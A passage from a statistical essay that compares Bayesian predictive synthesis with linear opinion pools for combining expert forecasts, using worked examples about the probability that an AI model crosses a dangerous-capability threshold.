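| Crossing | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
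| No crossing | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68 |

The weights in each row sum to one, but the two results sum to 1.16. This total depends on the assessors' forecasts as well as the weights. It would be 0.84 if the assessors swapped forecasts, and it equals one only when their forecasts agree.

Dividing by the total produces a valid forecast, with a probability of 0.48/1.16 = 0.414 for a crossing, but it is hard to say what beliefs about the assessors would justify it. No fixed synthesis function can produce the rescaled forecast, because it is not a straight-line function of either report.

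### Giving the remainder to a baseline

Johnson and West, in the version of their paper published in *Statistical Science* in 2025, derive outcome-dependent weights from the general synthesis formula instead. Their synthesis function is a mixture:

α(y | x) = w₀(x)f₀(y) + w₁(x₁)δ(y − x₁) + … + wₖ(xₖ)δ(y − xₖ).

If the assessors named exact values, the decision maker would believe assessor i with probability wᵢ(xᵢ), which depends on the value named. The remaining probability, w₀(x) = 1 − Σwᵢ(xᵢ), goes to the decision maker's fallback forecast, the baseline distribution f₀. Putting this into the synthesis formula gives

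p(y | H) = c₀f₀(y) + w₁(y)f₁(y) + … + wₖ(y)fₖ(y).

Each weight depends on the outcome because believing an assessor who names xᵢ means believing that y = xᵢ. The constant c₀ brings the total to one.

This derivation rules out the weights in the table. If Assessor 1 named "no crossing" and Assessor 2 named "crossing", each would receive 0.7, and a decision maker cannot believe two contradictory answers with a total probability of 1.4. Dividing all four weights by 1.4 is the smallest proportional cut that brings this total down to 1. The assessors then contribute 0.343 to a crossing and 0.486 to no crossing, and the baseline gets the remaining 0.171. If the baseline gives a crossing a probability of 0.1, the forecast is 0.343 + 0.171 × 0.1 = 0.36. With a baseline of 0.5, it is 0.43. Rescaling the assessors' two contributions to sum to 1 gives the same forecast as a baseline of 0.414, but that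 baseline would have to change with every new pair of reports.

For a yes-or-no crossing, letting the weights depend on the outcome adds very little. With a baseline of 0.1, the formula gives the same forecast as a linear pool with constant weights of 0.243 on Assessor 1, 0.471 on Assessor 2 and 0.286 on the baseline, whatever the two assessors report. Any other weights of this type also reduce to a formula with constant coefficients, though the coefficients may not sum to one. Such weights can therefore add something new only when the assessors forecast a score or at least three possible outcomes.

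The baseline also differs from the decision maker's prior, which is a mixture of the baseline and the reports the decision maker expects to receive, reweighted in the same way. Johnson and West consider a widely spread baseline a natural choice. It allows for the possibility that all the assessors are wrong, which a linear pool of their forecasts alone cannot do.

### Gaussian weights

For scores, the decision maker has to choose a weight for every possible value. Johnson and West's first proposal is a bell-shaped curve,

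wᵢ(xᵢ) = qᵢ exp(−(xᵢ − μᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²)).

The decision maker trusts assessor i most for outcomes near μᵢ, and σᵢ determines how quickly that trust falls as outcomes move away from μᵢ. The maximum weights qᵢ sum to one, so the assessors' combined weight never exceeds one.

These weights change both the shape of an assessor's forecast and its share of the total. If the assessor reports a normal distribution with mean f and variance s, the part that enters the mixture is also normal, with its mean pulled towards μ. Its share is

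q × √(σ² / (σ² + s)) × exp(−(f − μ)² / (2(σ² + s))).

In one of Johnson and West's examples, the baseline is N(0, 1) and the single assessor has q = 0.5, μ = 0 and σ = 1. The formula gives a report of N(1, 0.1) a weight of 0.30, but it gives an equally precise report of N(2, 0.1) a weight of only 0.08.

Suppose the capability threshold is also 2. The second report then puts the probability of a crossing at one half. Combining it with the baseline at constant weights of 0.5 gives 0.26, but the Gaussian weight reduces the answer to 0.04. This reduction is reasonable if the assessor has a poor record with high scores. In the example, however, μ is just the forecast the decision maker expected, so the method discounts a warning because it is surprising. If the decision maker trusted the assessor about high scores and set μ to 2, the probability would be 0.25. A decision maker who uses Gaussian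 weights for dangerous capabilities should therefore base each μ on the assessor's expertise or record.

Johnson and West also describe an inverted version, the Gaussian well, which gives the least weight near μ. It suits a decision maker who distrusts an assessor in one region, or who wants to discount a forecast that only repeats what they already believed.

### Weights that depend on the other assessors

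The weight on one assessor can also depend on the values the others give. Johnson and West suggest that if one of three models disagrees with the other two, the decision maker might give it half the weight, particularly if the other two use similar data. If one model disagrees with 99 others, the decision maker might ignore it.

Weights of this kind can sum to one for every combination of named values, so they do not need a baseline. Rescaling the original weights in the event case to sum to one gives a forecast of 0.4, the same as the equally weighted linear pool. When the assessors name different outcomes, their original weights are either both 0.7 or both 0.3, so each becomes one half. When they name the same outcome, the weights do not matter.

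Another of Johnson and West's examples does change the forecast. It makes the weight on Assessor 2 proportional to exp(x₂ − x₁) and the weight on Assessor 1 proportional to 1, which favours whoever names the higher value. If a crossing counts as 1 and no crossing as 0, an assessor who names a crossing alone gets a weight of 0.73. The chance that both name a crossing is 0.12 and the chance that exactly one does is 0.56, so the forecast in the event case is 0.12 + 0.56 × 0.73 = 0.53. This is a good forecast only if assessors who name a crossing alone are usually right. The weights may appeal to someone worried about missing a dangerous capability, but if the real concern is the harm from a miss, it would be clearer to leave the forecast alone and act at a lower probability.

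For scores, Johnson and West develop two rules based on how far each value lies from what the other assessors' values would predict. Let eᵢ be that distance and νᵢ the variance that the decision maker expects it to have. The consensus weight is

wᵢ(x) = qᵢ exp(−eᵢ² / (2νᵢ)),

which reduces the influence of an assessor who strays from the others. The herding weight is

wᵢ(x) = qᵢ (1 − d exp(−eᵢ² / (2νᵢ))),

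which reduces the influence of an assessor whose value the others already made predictable. The number d, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the discount.

Suppose two assessors both name a score of 1.5. The decision maker expected each value to have mean 0 and variance 1, and uses q = 0.5 for both assessors and d = 1. The weights depend on how closely the decision maker expected the two values to move together:

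| Expected correlation | Consensus: each assessor | Consensus: baseline | Herding: each assessor | Herding: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| −0.7 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.499 | 0.002 |

If the decision maker thinks the assessors copy each other, the herding rule largely ignores their agreement. If the assessors usually disagree, the rule gives them nearly all the weight. The consensus rule does the reverse. Both rules fit the synthesis formula, so the decision maker has to choose between them on other grounds.

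The herding rule handles overlapping evidence crudely. If two assessors rely on the same source, that source should be counted once. But in the first row the two assessors get a combined weight of 0.18 and the baseline gets the rest, so even the evidence they share has little effect. A smaller d makes the discount milder. In their earlier version, Johnson and West combine the two rules, with settings that halve an assessor's weight if the value is exactly what the others would predict and also halve it if the value is about five standard deviations away. They say these settings depend largely on how strong an effect the decision maker wants.

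### Two tests on the price of the euro

Johnson and West tried the method on the daily price of the euro in dollars over the last 130 trading days of 2016. The assessors were three statistical models that forecast the price five days ahead, and a simpler model served as the baseline. The synthesis used consensus weights, and each day it updated its estimates of the models' biases, their correlations and their maximum weights.

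| Method | Five days ahead, 130 days | One day ahead, 100 days (earlier version) |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Equal pool | 1.05 | 0.998 |
| Bayesian model averaging | 1.09 | 0.986 |
| Best single model | 1.09 | 0.979 |

The figures are root mean square errors relative to the synthesis, so lower is better. For forecasts five days ahead, the equal pool's error was 5% larger than the synthesis's, and its logarithmic score was worse. Adding the baseline to the equal pool gave a relative error of 1.06, so the baseline alone does not explain the improvement. But the synthesis could also correct biases and learn how much to trust each model, and the study does not separate these effects from the effect of the consensus weights.

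The consensus weights did change how the synthesis used the models. The synthesis favoured the model with the largest individual error, 1.15, but used the baseline instead whenever that model's forecasts differed too much from what the other two implied. The other two received very little weight and served mainly as a check.

In the earlier version, with one-day forecasts, the synthesis had no clear advantage, and one of the individual models had the lowest error. Johnson and West explain that noise dominates daily prices and that their models make similar forecasts one day ahead. This agrees with Elliott's argument that better weights help less when more of a series is unpredictable, which *The Evolution of Forecast Density Combinations in Economics* (Aastveit, Mitchell and colleagues, 2018) summarises. But the versions also used different weight functions, so the forecast horizon may not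 be the only reason their results differ. The five-day result is also weaker evidence than 130 forecasts might suggest, because the forecast periods overlap and cover only 26 separate trading weeks of a single currency.

### Why fitted Gaussian weights stop depending on the outcome

A decision maker can estimate μ, σ and q from past results instead of choosing them by judgment. Matano and Irie (2026), in *Outcome-dependent density combination by mixture Bayesian predictive synthesis*, found that the fitted Gaussian weights can be almost constant, even though they are meant to vary with the outcome.

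The maximum weights cause part of the problem. Suppose Assessor 1 is right about all negative scores and Assessor 2 about all positive ones. The ideal rule would give Assessor 1 full weight below zero and Assessor 2 full weight above it. But the two maximum weights sum to one, so giving Assessor 1 full weight below zero would leave Assessor 2 with no weight at any score.

Narrowing the bell curves does not help either. If an assessor reports a normal distribution with variance 1, centred where the decision maker trusts them most, and q = 0.5, their total weight is 0.35 when σ² = 1 and 0.15 when σ² = 0.1. All the lost weight goes to the baseline and none to the other assessor, so making the weights more sensitive to the outcome means relying more on the baseline. If the baseline is poor, the best fit uses very wide curves and is close to a linear pool with constant weights, whereas a good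 baseline can take most of the weight.

Matano and Irie prove that, under regularity conditions, as data accumulate the estimates settle on the parameter values that predict best, even if no values give the true distribution. They then calculate where the estimates would settle in an example where one third of outcomes come from the left half of N(0, 1) and two thirds from the right half of N(0, 4). One assessor always reports N(0, 1) and the other N(0, 4), so each is right on one side of zero.

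With a widely spread baseline, N(0, 100), the best σ² is infinite for the first assessor and 119 for the second. The baseline gets 2% of the weight, and the expected logarithmic score improves on constant weights by 0.001. With a baseline that has the same mean and variance as the true distribution, the best values of σ² are 1.7 and 6.4, and the baseline gets 58% of the weight. The expected score is then 1.829, compared with 1.958 for constant weights and 1.824 for the true distribution. This forecast is nearly as good as the true distribution, but it depends on a baseline with the right mean and variance. The weights don't switch from one assessor to the other at zero in either case.

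Johnson and West advise using a widely spread baseline, which is a sensible safeguard when all the assessors might be wrong. But with fitted Gaussian weights, such a baseline can remove the dependence on the outcome that the method was meant to provide.

### Softmax weights

Matano and Irie propose giving each assessor a numerical rating ηᵢ that depends on the value named, and turning the ratings into weights with the softmax function:

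wᵢ(x) = exp(ηᵢ(xᵢ)) / (1 + exp(η₁(x₁)) + … + exp(ηₖ(xₖ))).

The 1 in the denominator is the baseline's term. The weights always sum to one, and an assessor's weight can come as close to one as needed to fit the data. When one assessor's rating falls, the other assessors and the baseline all gain weight.

In the simpler version, the rating is linear in xᵢ, so trust in an assessor rises or falls steadily with the score. In one of Matano and Irie's illustrations, the ratings are 0.6 − 2x for the first assessor and 0.6 + 2x for the second. If both name 0, each gets a weight of 0.39. If both name 1, the first gets 0.02 and the second 0.92, and these weights are swapped if both name −1. In the other version, the rating is quadratic, so the decision maker can trust one assessor about typical results and another about extreme ones in either direction.

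Matano and Irie also let the synthesis correct each assessor's forecast. The decision maker shifts the value an assessor names by an estimated bias and adds some uncertainty, instead of believing that the outcome is exactly that value. This makes the method more flexible, but the data may not show whether an assessor is biased or is more reliable in some regions than others. Matano and Irie therefore have to use informative priors for the corrections.

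### Ten, a hundred and a thousand past results

Matano and Irie compared the methods in two simulations. In the first, half of the outcomes lie between −2 and 2 and come from N(0, 1), and the other half lie outside that range and come from N(0, 9). One assessor reports N(0, 1) and the other N(0, 9), so the ideal rule would use the first assessor in the centre and the second in the tails. The second simulation uses the earlier left-and-right distribution, but the assessors are wrong about both location and spread, reporting N(0.5, 0.64) and N(−0.5, 2.56).

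The researchers fitted each method to 10, 100 or 1,000 past outcomes and tested it on 10,000 new ones. The table gives the average logarithmic scores, with the signs reversed so that lower is better:

| Method | Centre and tails: 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Left and right: 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight pool | 2.65 | 2.64 | 2.64 | 2.22 | 2.21 | 2.19 |
| Linear pool, fitted constant weights | 2.50 | 2.49 | 2.50 | 2.21 | 2.10 | 2.07 |
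| Kapetanios and colleagues' method, constant within regions | 3.05 | 2.50 | 2.47 | 2.08 | 1.91 | 1.85 |
| Synthesis, fitted Gaussian weights | 2.63 | 2.53 | 2.50 | 1.99 | 1.90 | 1.83 |
| Synthesis, straight-line softmax | 2.56 | 2.49 | 2.48 | 1.96 | 1.87 | 1.82 |
| Synthesis, quadratic softmax | 2.53 | 2.48 | 2.47 | 1.95 | 1.87 | 1.82 |

With ten past results, the linear pool with fitted weights scores 0.03 better in the first simulation and 0.26 worse in the second. Each figure comes from a single simulated set of past results, so a different ten outcomes might reverse the first result. Chance clearly has some effect, because in the first simulation the linear pool scored 0.01 worse with 1,000 past results than with 100.

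The first simulation is the better test of outcome-dependent weights, because the assessors' distributions need no correction. A forecaster who knew the true distribution would score 2.45. With 1,000 past results, the quadratic softmax weights close about 60% of the gap between the linear pool and this ideal, but the score improves by only 0.03. With 100 results, the softmax weights and the linear pool score almost the same. Kapetanios and colleagues' method also does well with 1,000 results, but with ten it has the worst score in the table.

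In the second simulation, the synthesis does much better than the linear pool even with ten results. However, the version with Gaussian weights achieves nearly all of this improvement, and Matano and Irie found that its fitted weights were close to constant. With 1,000 results, the Gaussian version scores 1.828, compared with 2.069 for the linear pool and 1.821 for the better softmax version, so outcome-dependent weights seem to account for less than 0.01 of the gain. The synthesis probably does better because it corrects the assessors' biases, which the linear pool does not do.

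The corrections are hard to interpret. The second assessor's distribution was centred 0.5 too low. With 1,000 past results, the straight-line version estimated this error at 0 and the quadratic version estimated it at 1.0, yet their scores differed by only 0.002. A decision maker could therefore get a good forecast from either version without learning what was wrong with the assessor.

Matano and Irie also tried Gaussian weights with the width σ fixed at 1, roughly as a decision maker with little data would set it by judgment. Fixing the width avoids the drift towards constant weights, but in the first simulation, with 1,000 past results, it scored 2.71, worse than the equal-weight pool, because the baseline had to account for the tails.

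### A cinema manager's problem

Matano and Irie's last test uses real forecasts by one expert, which Pratt and Schlaifer had published along with revenue figures for two cinemas, the Brattle and the Harvard Square. For each programme, the expert gave a median, two quartiles, and "astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values, which Matano and Irie treat as the 1% and 99% points. They treat the five numbers as coming from five assessors, each naming one exact value.

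They fitted the weights to 52 programmes at the Brattle and 42 at the Harvard Square, and tested them on the next 26 and 21. The baseline was a normal distribution fitted to each cinema's first 24 programmes. For comparison, they also fitted a normal curve directly to the expert's five numbers for each programme, without learning from past errors. The signs of the logarithmic scores are again reversed, so lower is better throughout:

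| Method | Brattle: log score | Brattle: CRPS | Harvard Square: log score | Harvard Square: CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal curve through the expert's numbers | 0.059 | 0.141 | 0.325 | 0.167 |
| Gaussian weights | 0.088 | 0.140 | 0.263 | 0.171 |
| Straight-line softmax | 0.042 | 0.138 | 0.216 | 0.166 |
| Quadratic softmax | 0.047 | 0.138 | 0.213 | 0.165 |

A softmax version has the best score in every column, but its continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is only 2% better than the normal curve's at the Brattle and 1% better at the Harvard Square. With Gaussian weights, the baseline again receives most of the weight.

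The two softmax versions perform about equally well, even though the quadratic version's weights vary considerably with the outcome and the straight-line version's are nearly constant. As in the second simulation, the benefit probably comes mostly from learning how far the results tend to fall from each of the expert's numbers. A constant-weight pool with the same corrections would have tested this directly, but Matano and Irie did not include one.

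They also say that the method's success "critically depends" on the priors for the softmax coefficients. For the cinemas, they chose priors that already favoured using each of the expert's numbers near the matching part of the revenue distribution. Even with about fifty past results from one person on very similar questions, the method still relied heavily on the decision maker's judgment about where to trust each number.

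## Which failures of the linear pool does synthesis repair?

The decision maker can choose almost any synthesis function, so a fair test of Bayesian predictive synthesis is whether, for each failure of the linear pool, some function chosen before the reports arrive would remove it. The results below are derived from the synthesis formula unless they are attributed to an author. Most of them assume that the decision maker knows how the assessors' evidence is related. This assumption favors synthesis, so a failure that remains under it will probably remain in practice too.

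### Bias and range

Suppose two assessors both report N(70, 36) for a percentage score, and the threshold is 70. Every linear pool of their forecasts gives a probability of 0.5 that the score crosses the threshold, even if both assessors usually forecast five points too high. Johnson and West correct for this bias inside the synthesis function. If assessor i said the score would be xᵢ, the decision maker would believe it to be xᵢ − βᵢ, where βᵢ is that assessor's expected bias. The assessor's term in the mixture becomes wᵢfᵢ(y + βᵢ), which is the reported density fᵢ shifted down by βᵢ and weighted by wᵢ. With βᵢ = 5 for both assessors, both densities move to N(65, 36), and the probability of a crossing falls to 0.20.

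Regression synthesis can produce a forecast outside the assessors' range even after correcting for bias. The earlier regression, with an intercept of −13 and coefficients of 0.6, turns two reports that each have a mean of 70 into a forecast with a mean of 71. This happens because the decision maker's prior mean was 50, and two unrelated high reports are stronger evidence against it than one.

For a yes-or-no crossing, a baseline distribution can also move the forecast outside the range of the assessors' reports, but only towards the baseline. If the baseline gives a crossing a probability of 0.9 and has half the weight, equally weighted reports of 0.2 and 0.6 produce 0.65, and two reports of 0.2 produce 0.55. This helps if the assessors always lean the same way, but not if they are too cautious in both directions, as members of a panel with separate evidence are.

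### Forecasts that are too wide

In the score case, the result is y = s₁ + s₂, and the assessors report N(s₁, 1) and N(s₂, 1). Take a regression synthesis with no intercept, the same coefficient θ on each assessor and residual variance v. By McAlinn and West's formulas, its mean is θ(s₁ + s₂) = θy and its variance is V = v + 2θ². The error is (1 − θ)y, with a mean square of 2(1 − θ)², so the expected logarithmic score is

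½ ln(2πV) + (1 − θ)²/V.

Lower scores are better. When θ is above ½, V exceeds the squared error even with v = 0, so any residual variance makes the score worse. With v = 0, setting the score's derivative to zero gives θ² + θ − 1 = 0, so the best coefficient is about 0.618.

| Forecast in the score case | Variance | Squared error | Log score | Results inside the 50% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
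| Linear pool, equal weights | 1.50 (average) | 0.50 | 1.32 | 75% |
| Synthesis, coefficient 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.07 | 50% |
| Synthesis, coefficient 0.618 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 72% |
| Synthesis, coefficient 0.707 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 90% |
| Synthesis, coefficient 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.27 | 100% |

The best synthesis scores much better than the pool, mostly because its centre is more accurate, but it is still overdispersed. The variance of its probability integral transform, Gneiting and Ranjan's measure of dispersion, is 0.045, hardly closer to the ideal 0.083 than the pool's 0.042. When s₁ = 1.5 and s₂ = 0.5, both methods put the probability of crossing the threshold at 0.19, although the model reaches it.

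A decision maker who wants intervals of the right width can use a coefficient of 0.5, but the centre will be less accurate and the score worse. No coefficient gives both the right centre and the right width. A coefficient of 1 puts the centre exactly on the result but gives the forecast a variance of 2, which makes it as wide as a forecast made with no evidence.

This happens because the formula carries the reported spreads through to the final forecast. Assessor 1 reports a variance of 1 because they cannot see s₂. Assessor 2 can see it, so the decision maker, who has both reports, need not share that uncertainty. But the synthesis still draws x₁ at random from Assessor 1's distribution, as though Assessor 1's ignorance of s₂ were noise in the evidence about s₁.

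Requiring the synthesis to match the prior makes the problem worse. The best-scoring synthesis, averaged over all the reports the decision maker might receive, gives the result a variance of 1.53, but the correct prior, N(0, 2), has a variance of 2. Among regressions that match this prior, the best has a coefficient of 0.707, and its variance is nearly six times its squared error.

The forecast is still too wide, though by less, when the two assessors together cannot see everything. If the result also has a third independent part, with variance 1, that neither assessor sees, each reports a variance of 2 and the best coefficient is 0.65. The forecast's variance is then 1.70, while its squared error is 1.24.

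The decision maker can remove the problem by entering only the assessors' means, as though each assessor had named an exact value. The synthesis is then an ordinary regression of results on those means, and the only spread in the forecast is the residual variance v. In the example with a third part, the right values are θ = 1 and v = 1, so the variance and the squared error are both 1. In the original score case, the forecast is exactly right. Matano and Irie enter point forecasts in the same way for the cinema data, although the expert in that case had not given any distributions.

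When the synthesis discards the assessors' reported spreads, v has to come entirely from past errors or from judgment. The combined forecast therefore gets no wider when an assessor reports a much wider distribution than usual because the next evaluation is unfamiliar. The decision maker can let v depend on the reported spreads, but has to work out that relationship separately.

### Two assessors who agree

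For a crossing forecast by two assessors, the synthesis function has only four values. Let a₁₁ be the probability that the decision maker would adopt if both assessors named a crossing, a₁₀ if only Assessor 1 did, a₀₁ if only Assessor 2 did, and a₀₀ if neither did. Reports of q₁ and q₂ then give

p* = a₁₁q₁q₂ + a₁₀q₁(1 − q₂) + a₀₁(1 − q₁)q₂ + a₀₀(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂).

Hold either report fixed, and the result is a straight line in the other.

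Now suppose that both assessors report p. With no baseline, the decision maker believes them whenever they name the same outcome, so a₁₁ = 1 and a₀₀ = 0. With equal treatment, a₁₀ and a₀₁ are the same number, a. The formula becomes p² + 2ap(1 − p), which differs from p by

(2a − 1)p(1 − p).

This change is the same for p = 0.8 as for p = 0.2. In the earlier example with separate evidence, two reports of 0.8 should give 0.94 and two of 0.2 should give 0.06. Setting a to 0.94 gives the correct result for two reports of 0.8, but two reports of 0.2 then give 0.34 instead of 0.06, and one report of 0.8 with one of 0.2 gives 0.80 instead of 0.50.

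No synthesis of two assessors, with or without a baseline, can make both high reports higher and low reports lower, whatever the values of a₁₁ and a₀₀. When both assessors report p, the change p* − p is at most a quadratic in p. Because p* is a probability, the change cannot be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1. To lower 0.2 and raise 0.8, it would have to be negative at 0.2 and positive at 0.8. It would then equal zero at three different points, but a quadratic can do that at no more than two.

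In this example, the best synthesis is the linear pool. Only one set of forecasts has the best expected logarithmic score, and swapping the two assessors, or swapping "crossing" and "no crossing", leaves the example unchanged. The best synthesis function can therefore treat the assessors alike and the outcomes alike, which means a₁₀ = a₀₁ = ½ and a₀₀ = 1 − a₁₁. Two reports of 0.8 then give a forecast of 0.2 + 0.6a₁₁. The right answer is above 0.8, so a₁₁ should take its largest possible value, 1, which gives the equally weighted pool.

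In the stricter version of the theory, where the decision maker specifies only the expected reports, the assessors' effects are additive under Masuda and Irie's formula. If there is no baseline and the assessors are treated equally, *a* must then be ½, so the linear pool is the only option.

The decision maker's prior can be just as restrictive when the assessors disagree. In the event case, with a prior of 0.1, separate evidence, and reports of 0.2 and 0.6, the right answer was 0.77. Suppose the decision maker also expects each report to average 0.1, and let e be the expected product of the two reports. The expected chance of drawing two latent crossings is then e, and the expected chance of drawing one from Assessor 2 alone is 0.1 − e. These add up to 0.1, so a decision maker who would be certain of a crossing in both situations must give it zero probability in the other two, or the expected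 forecast would exceed the prior. The synthesis is then 0.12 + 0.48 = 0.6, which is Assessor 2's forecast. No consistent synthesis can give a higher forecast if e is at most 0.06. That condition holds even for two assessors who always report the same number, either 0.6 or 0.

### Three or more assessors

With three assessors, p* can be a cubic in the shared report, which makes a useful synthesis possible. Suppose the decision maker believes whichever outcome most of the assessors name. If all three report p, the forecast is p³ + 3p²(1 − p), so three reports of 0.8 give 0.896 and three of 0.2 give 0.104. The forecast of 0.896 is an improvement on 0.8, but three separate pieces of evidence that each favour a crossing by 4 to 1 should give 64/65, or about 0.985.

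The expected logarithmic score, averaged over all combinations of high and low reports, is 0.41 for the pool, 0.33 for the majority rule and 0.28 for the correct forecast. The majority rule closes about two thirds of the gap between the pool and the correct forecast. When five assessors all say 0.8, the majority rule gives 0.942, as does the beta-transformed pool with α = β = 3. A developer that has promised to act at 0.9 would then act, whereas it would not under a linear pool, which gives 0.8 for these forecasts whatever the weights.

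But the majority rule pushes forecasts away from one half, and most dangerous capabilities have a prior probability well below that. Suppose the prior is 0.1 and three assessors with separate evidence each report 0.4. The prior odds are 1 to 9, and each assessor's evidence multiplies them by 6, so the combined odds should be 6³/9 = 24 to 1, a probability of 0.96. The majority rule instead lowers the forecast from 0.4 to 0.35.

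The decision maker can instead choose a rule that returns 0.1 when all three assessors report 0.1, since those reports contain no evidence beyond the prior. Among synthesis functions that do this and treat the assessors alike, the highest probability any can give for three reports of 0.4 is 0.48, half of what the evidence warrants. The function that reaches it assigns a probability of 1 to two or three latent crossings and 0.30 to one.

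### Modelling the reports themselves

A straight-line formula could have repaired the example with two assessors. Take

p* = 0.735q₁ + 0.735q₂ − 0.235.

It gives 0.94 for two reports of 0.8, 0.06 for two of 0.2 and 0.50 for one of each, all exactly right. It is not a valid synthesis, because two assessors who were certain of a crossing would produce a "probability" of 1.24. These assessors only report 0.8 or 0.2, but a synthesis function must also give a proper probability when both report 1.

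Formulas of this kind follow from ordinary statistical models. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) starts from a model of what each assessor has observed and derives the decision maker's probability given the reports. In one example, the assessors watch separate trials and estimate the chance that the next one will succeed. Suppose all success rates are equally likely beforehand and each of two assessors sees two trials, both successful. Each reports 3/4. Someone who had seen all four trials would report 5/6, and the formula gives the same answer by weighting each report by 2/3 and the shared prior of 1/2 by −1/3. The prior's weight is negative because both reports already include the prior, which should count only once.

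For two reports of 0.8, this approach multiplies the odds, as before, and gives the right answer of 0.94. It also works in the score case, even if the assessors give only their crossing probabilities of 0.31 and 0.07. With the threshold at 2 and a known variance of 1, the first report implies s₁ = 1.5 and the second implies s₂ = 0.5, so the decision maker can add the two parts.

These calculations are Bayesian, but they are not synthesis in its standard form, because the answer is generally not linear in each report, or would not be a valid probability if the assessors were certain. They also require modelling every possible combination of reports, which synthesis was designed to avoid.

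A likelihood model doesn't always favour a bolder forecast, either. Lichtendahl and colleagues measure boldness as distance from the base rate instead of from one half. If it rains on 10% of days, a forecast of 40% is bolder than one of 30%. They find that when all the assessors share information that the decision maker lacks, the case for a forecast bolder than the average is weaker, and the right forecast can even be more cautious than the average. Their method was more accurate than existing ones on two large public datasets, one of mortgage defaults and one of defective used cars. However, the forecasts came from algorithms, and there were plenty of past outcomes to fit.

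### Different weights for different scores

Synthesis does much better than the linear pool when each assessor can recognise a different result. In the earlier example, Assessor 1 could always recognise a low result and Assessor 2 a high one, but a linear pool with constant weights could never give a middle result a probability above ½.

A synthesis function forecasts every result perfectly if it predicts "low" when Assessor 1 names "low", "high" when Assessor 2 names "high", and "middle" otherwise. This works because Assessor 1 names "low" whenever a low result is coming and at no other time, and Assessor 2 does the same with "high".

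This synthesis function must depend on both values jointly. If each assessor's weight depended only on the value that assessor named, Assessor 1's weight on "low" and Assessor 2's weight on "high" could not total more than one, so at least one would be no more than ½. Johnson and West's more general mixture, in which each weight can depend on everyone's values, comes close. It gets low and high results exactly right and, with a baseline that gives each result ⅓, gives a middle result a probability of 0.83. It falls short because in a quarter of the draws Assessor 1 names "high" and Assessor 2 names "low", and a mixture can only put weight on the named values or the baseline.

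The repair depends on the decision maker knowing what each assessor can recognise. A decision maker who mixed up the two assessors would do worse than with the linear pool.

### Updating before or after

As before, let ℓ(y) be the likelihood of some new shared evidence and mᵢ the probability that assessor i's forecast gave to it. If the decision maker synthesizes first and then updates, assessor i contributes ℓ(y)wᵢ(y)fᵢ(y), up to a factor that is the same for everyone. If the assessors update first, each contributes wᵢ(y)ℓ(y)fᵢ(y)/mᵢ. Dividing by mᵢ gives more relative weight to assessors who thought the evidence less likely. A synthesis with fixed outcome-dependent weights is therefore not externally Bayesian.

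The event case can be illustrated with the outcome-dependent weights from the earlier example, after they were cut to make them valid. Assessor 1 has a weight of 0.214 on a crossing and 0.5 on no crossing, Assessor 2 has 0.5 on a crossing and 0.214 on no crossing, and the baseline gives a crossing a probability of 0.1. The combined forecast of a crossing is 0.36. Updating it on a test result that is four times as likely if the model will cross as if it won't raises it to 0.69. Updating the assessors' forecasts and the baseline on that result first, then combining them with the same weights, gives only 0.59. The gap of 0.10 between the two orders is about twice the linear pool's.

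Regression synthesis errs in the other direction. In the score case, suppose a noisy preliminary test gives a reading of 2, with an error variance of 1. If the forecasts are synthesized with the best-scoring coefficient and then updated on the test, the probability of a crossing is 0.26. If both assessors update before the synthesis, it is 0.41. The coefficients add up to more than one because the assessors had separate evidence, so applying them after the update gives too much weight to the test result, which both assessors share.

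If the linear pool's weights are updated by Bayes' rule, pooling the forecasts before updating on new evidence gives the same result as pooling them afterwards. *Combining Evidence* (Evans and Guo, 2022) justifies updating the weights this way by interpreting each one as the probability that an unknown index picks out that assessor's distribution.

The same correction also fixes the forecast when the weights depend on the outcome. Multiplying Assessor 1's weights by 1.6/2.08, Assessor 2's by 2.8/2.08 and the baseline's by 1.3/2.08 brings 0.59 back up to 0.69. (The numerators are the probabilities of the evidence under each forecast, and 2.08 is its probability under the synthesis, all on the same scale.) Assessor 1's weight on no crossing is now 0.385 and Assessor 2's weight on a crossing is 0.673. If Assessor 1 named no crossing and Assessor 2 named a crossing, the decision maker would have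 to give these contradictory outcomes a total probability of 1.06. The updated weights therefore give the right forecast for these reports, but they no longer form a valid synthesis function that the decision maker could use on other reports.

With outcome-dependent weights, the combined forecast can also lose a property that Evans and Guo value in the linear pool. If evidence raises every assessor's probability for an outcome, it raises the pool's too, and if it lowers them all, it lowers the pool's. Suppose two assessors and the baseline all give low, middle and high results ⅓ each, and a test reading has likelihoods under those results in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4. All three probabilities for a middle result fall from 0.33 to 0.29. A decision maker who trusts the assessors only about low results, with a weight of ½ each, starts with 0.56, 0.22 and 0.22, and their probability for a middle result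 rises from 0.22 to 0.24. The rise is correct given the starting forecast, but a panel might find it hard to accept.

The simplest precaution is to collect all the reports before the shared evidence arrives, synthesize them once, and then update the result on that evidence. If the assessors have already seen the evidence, the decision maker needs a new synthesis function that accounts for it.

### Asking about a score or about a crossing

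The linear pool gives the same probability of a crossing whether the assessors forecast the whole score or just the crossing, but synthesis generally does not. Suppose the bands are below 40%, from 40% up to 70%, and at least 70%, with the threshold at 70%. The decision maker trusts Assessor 1 mainly about low scores, with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for the three bands, and gives Assessor 2 a weight of 0.4 in every band. The baseline probability of a crossing is 0.5.

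| Assessor 1's report | Assessor 2's report | Weight on baseline | Synthesized probability of a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.46 |

The assessors' forecasts of a crossing are 0.2 and 0.6 in both rows, but the combined forecasts differ. This is because Assessor 1 shifted probability between two bands below the threshold, which changed the weight on the baseline. A decision maker who had asked only about the crossing would have received the same reports both times and given the same answer, which could match at most one of the combined forecasts.

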